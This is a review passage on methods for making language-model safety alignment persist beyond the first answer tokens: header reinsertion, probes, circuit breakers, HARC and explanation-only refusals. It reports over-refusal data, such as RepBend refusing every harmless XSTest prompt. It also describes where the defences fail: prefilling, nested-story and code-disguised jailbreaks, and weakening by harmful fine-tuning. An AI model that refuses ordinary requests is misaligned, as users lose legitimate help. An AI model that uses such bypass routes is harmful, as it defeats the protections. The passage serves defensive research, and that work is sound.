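Even the definition of failure varies. Qi and colleagues counted as failures only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score. *Any-Depth Alignment* looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so harmless nonsense would count as a failure. Comparing a fall from 57.0% to 4.5% in one paper with a fall from 23.0% to 0.5% in another therefore can't show which method is better.

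### Checking for harm while the model writes

Safety training has most of its effect just after the assistant header, where an answer normally starts. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses this as a defence by inserting the header again during the answer. In one version, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, adds the header to a temporary copy of the text, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

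Reinserting the header changes no weights. Each insertion acts as a new beginning, giving the model's shallow alignment another chance to work. The effect can be large. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time when its answer began with 100 harmful tokens. Reinserting the header raised this to more than 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

The other version applies a linear probe to the activations at the new header and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. The researchers trained the probe on harmful and harmless conversations, and it classified new ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. As the answers went on, harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate at the header but harder to separate at the last ordinary token. Information about harm seems to build up in the text but to become easy to read only when the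 model is about to start a new answer.

The table shows how often each method stopped Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, and how often it objected to harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous:

| Method | Stopped on AdvBench | Stopped on HEx-PHI | Objected on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
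| Header, then a short continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Header, then the probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The XSTest figures make the header methods look better than they are, because for these methods the column counts only objections raised by the checks. Many of the model's own refusals would add to that count. The probe adds very few false alarms, but it doesn't reduce the 14.0% that Gemma already refuses.

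Fine-tuning also weakened the probe much less than it weakened recovery training. The probe still stopped more than 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% after harmful fine-tuning. This fits the evidence that models can keep a signal of harm after they stop refusing. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate safety model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read 10,000 tokens.

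The probe reduced the success rate of four standard prompt attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. Those attacks weren't designed to fool the probe, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. Some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the answer, and anyone who runs the model themselves can switch the checks off.

*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025) describes a method for training a model directly to judge whether text is safe. The researchers argue that in ordinary alignment, a model has to learn this judgment indirectly, while also learning tone, style and other human preferences. They therefore add a special token at the start of the input and train the model to classify the text as safe or unsafe at that position. The model updates this judgment as it answers, using the request and what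 it has written so far.

The judgment affects the answer because later tokens can attend to the activations at the special token. More directly, if the classification changes to unsafe and stays there for a few tokens, the software inserts the opening of a refusal, and the model completes it with a reason. This applies the finding that even a base model will usually continue a refusal once someone has started it.

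In Llama-2-7B, attacks that had succeeded up to 93% of the time after ordinary refusal training succeeded less than 1% of the time with this method. The method added less than a fifth to the normal computation when it checked often at first, then less and less, and finally not at all. That schedule also has limited token depth, so it could miss a long answer that turned harmful late.

### Retraining the signals for harm and refusal

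In 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a training method that targets a model's activations instead of its words. It makes the activations for harmful text point in a different direction from the original ones, which should leave the model unable to continue the text properly, however it started. In principle, this avoids the problem of token depth because the disruption doesn't depend on an opening refusal.

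*HARC* also acts on activations but keeps the model's existing signals. Because many jailbreaks weaken one of these signals before the answer starts, its researchers train the two to appear together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, the loss is

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

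The loss is zero once both similarities reach the target $m$. For a harmless request, a similar loss pushes both similarities to zero or below. The same training applies to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The formula raises each signal separately on the same requests, without directly making one cause the other. The hope is that the model will then refuse whenever either is present.

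*HARC* compares several methods against four prompt attacks, which include persuasion and requests disguised as code. RepBend, in the table below, is another method that retrains activations along safety directions. The figures are average attack success rates and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refusals | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B, harmless refusals |
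|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

Circuit breakers worked well in Llama, with hardly any extra refusals, but did little in Qwen. One attack that hides the request inside nested stories succeeded against Qwen 63.7% of the time without circuit breakers and 64.7% with them. *HARC* also cites evidence that attacks spread over several messages can get past strong defences of this kind.

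HARC has the best balance in this comparison, and it left average ability almost unchanged. But some of its advantage over ordinary refusal training may have little to do with the two directions. Only HARC had a term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, and that term could explain much of the difference in refusals of harmless requests.

Requests disguised as code were the main exception, with success rates falling only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. These requests produce little harm signal, so the training has little to strengthen. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the success rate for disguised code fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the rates for the other three attacks fell to below 1%.

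The comparison doesn't include prefilling, so it reveals little about how many tokens deep HARC's protection reaches. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method. They found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break the protection. They think this is because HARC changes only a small part of the activations, which is also why it does so little damage to other abilities.

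### Changing the answers that models learn from

Most safety-training answers start with a stock refusal and then explain it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples whose answers contained only the refusal statement, only the explanation, or both. A model trained on the explanation-only answers learns to answer a harmful request by describing why the act is dangerous or illegal, without saying "I'm sorry, but I cannot".

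The explanations alone produced far fewer false refusals. The table shows how often two of the models complied:

| Model and training answers | Harmful requests, AdvBench | Harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless requests, XSTest | Harmless requests, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both parts | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, both parts | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
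| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |

Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable. That's fair for the jailbreak benchmarks, where average harmful compliance fell from 21% to 20% in Llama and from 16% to 15% in Mistral. But both models complied more often with the direct requests in MaliciousInstruct, so the change seems to make them slightly less safe in that respect. Average ability barely changed, although Llama's score on one broad knowledge test fell from 52.3% to 46.5%.

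They also tested why the opening matters. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the answer raised Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 60%. Replacing the statement with "Thank you for asking!" raised compliance only to 44%, although that phrase has nothing to do with refusing. So part of the problem is that every safety answer starts the same way, which lets the model link that opening to alarming words. In another test, they added refusal statements only to training answers about requests containing the word "shoot". Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, but hardly changed for requests with most of the other words they tested.

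The results fit the view that ordinary safety training teaches a shortcut at the first token. They don't show that removing the shortcut makes safety deeper, because the main tests didn't start the model's response with harmful text. A model trained on explanations could resist that attack better, since it has no stock phrase for an attacker to bypass, or worse, since it has had no more practice than an ordinary model at turning back from a harmful answer.

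OpenAI made a more radical change in 2025, when it moved from refusals to what it calls safe completions with GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to help or decline. Safe-completion training instead penalises answers that break OpenAI's policies and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model can give general information and leave out dangerous details. This is useful for questions with both innocent and harmful uses, such as many in biology and computer security.

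Judging the answer should in principle also give later tokens a stronger training signal, because two answers can start with the same words but earn different rewards depending on how much dangerous detail follows. In Young's terms, more of the harm information lies later in the answer. But if the model trains only on answers it writes itself, it will still get little practice with harmful openings someone else supplies.

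### What deeper safety costs

A safer model can be less useful because it refuses harmless requests or gets worse at ordinary tasks. In a North Carolina State University news release, the computer scientist Jung-Eun Kim calls the loss of accuracy an "alignment tax". Peter Henderson, a senior researcher on Qi and colleagues' paper, told O'Regan that deepening safety is "a careful balancing act". O'Regan writes that restricting only the first few tokens leaves a chatbot more flexible, and that it would lose some of its abilities under tighter constraints.

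Recovery training, targeted completion and HARC all left scores on standard tests of ability nearly unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests are a bigger concern, as the results for DPO and RepBend show. On Qwen, RepBend has the lowest attack success rate of any method, but the model also refuses every harmless XSTest prompt, so the low rate doesn't show that it recognises harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether recovery training makes models refuse more harmless requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* says that the training often leads models to reject 10% or more of harmless requests, and reports higher over-refusal in Llama-2. But in its results for Gemma, the model refused slightly less often on XSTest after recovery training than before, and almost never on ordinary tests of maths, programming and knowledge.

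These benchmarks may also miss the most likely side effect, which is that a model trained to stop partway through harmful text might break off a crime novel, a history of chemical weapons or a long answer about computer security. Short questions that only sound dangerous don't test this. A better test would give the model the first few hundred tokens of legitimate answers on sensitive subjects and count how often it stops partway.

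### Whether more divergence means more safety

Recovery training raised the KL divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues had intended. The increase alone doesn't show that the model is safer, because a model that wrote random words after the tenth token would also have a high divergence.

Bach and colleagues' results show how easy it is to raise divergence from the base model. Before developing targeted completion, they tried lowering the probability of tokens favoured by the base model while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated its answer. This raised the divergence from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of the answer, and from about 0.5 to 6 by the twentieth token. They take the sustained divergence as a sign that safety now extends to later positions. The fall in the success of four-token prefilling, from 47.5% to 0.2%, is better evidence, because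 a method that penalises agreement with the base model is bound to increase divergence from it.

A large divergence isn't necessary either, because small increases in the chance of refusing add up over a long answer. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* stops nearly every harmful answer without changing the model's probabilities.

Prateek Mittal considers deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences. He seems right that it is not sufficient, since recovery training does not stop some prompt attacks and nearly all harmful fine-tuning. Whether deeper alignment is necessary depends on who controls the software. A company that runs its own model can stop many harmful answers with checks during generation, even if the model's alignment is shallow. Someone who downloads the weights can remove those checks, so only the training still protects the model. But that person can also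 fine-tune the model, and none of the deeper training methods has reliably withstood that.
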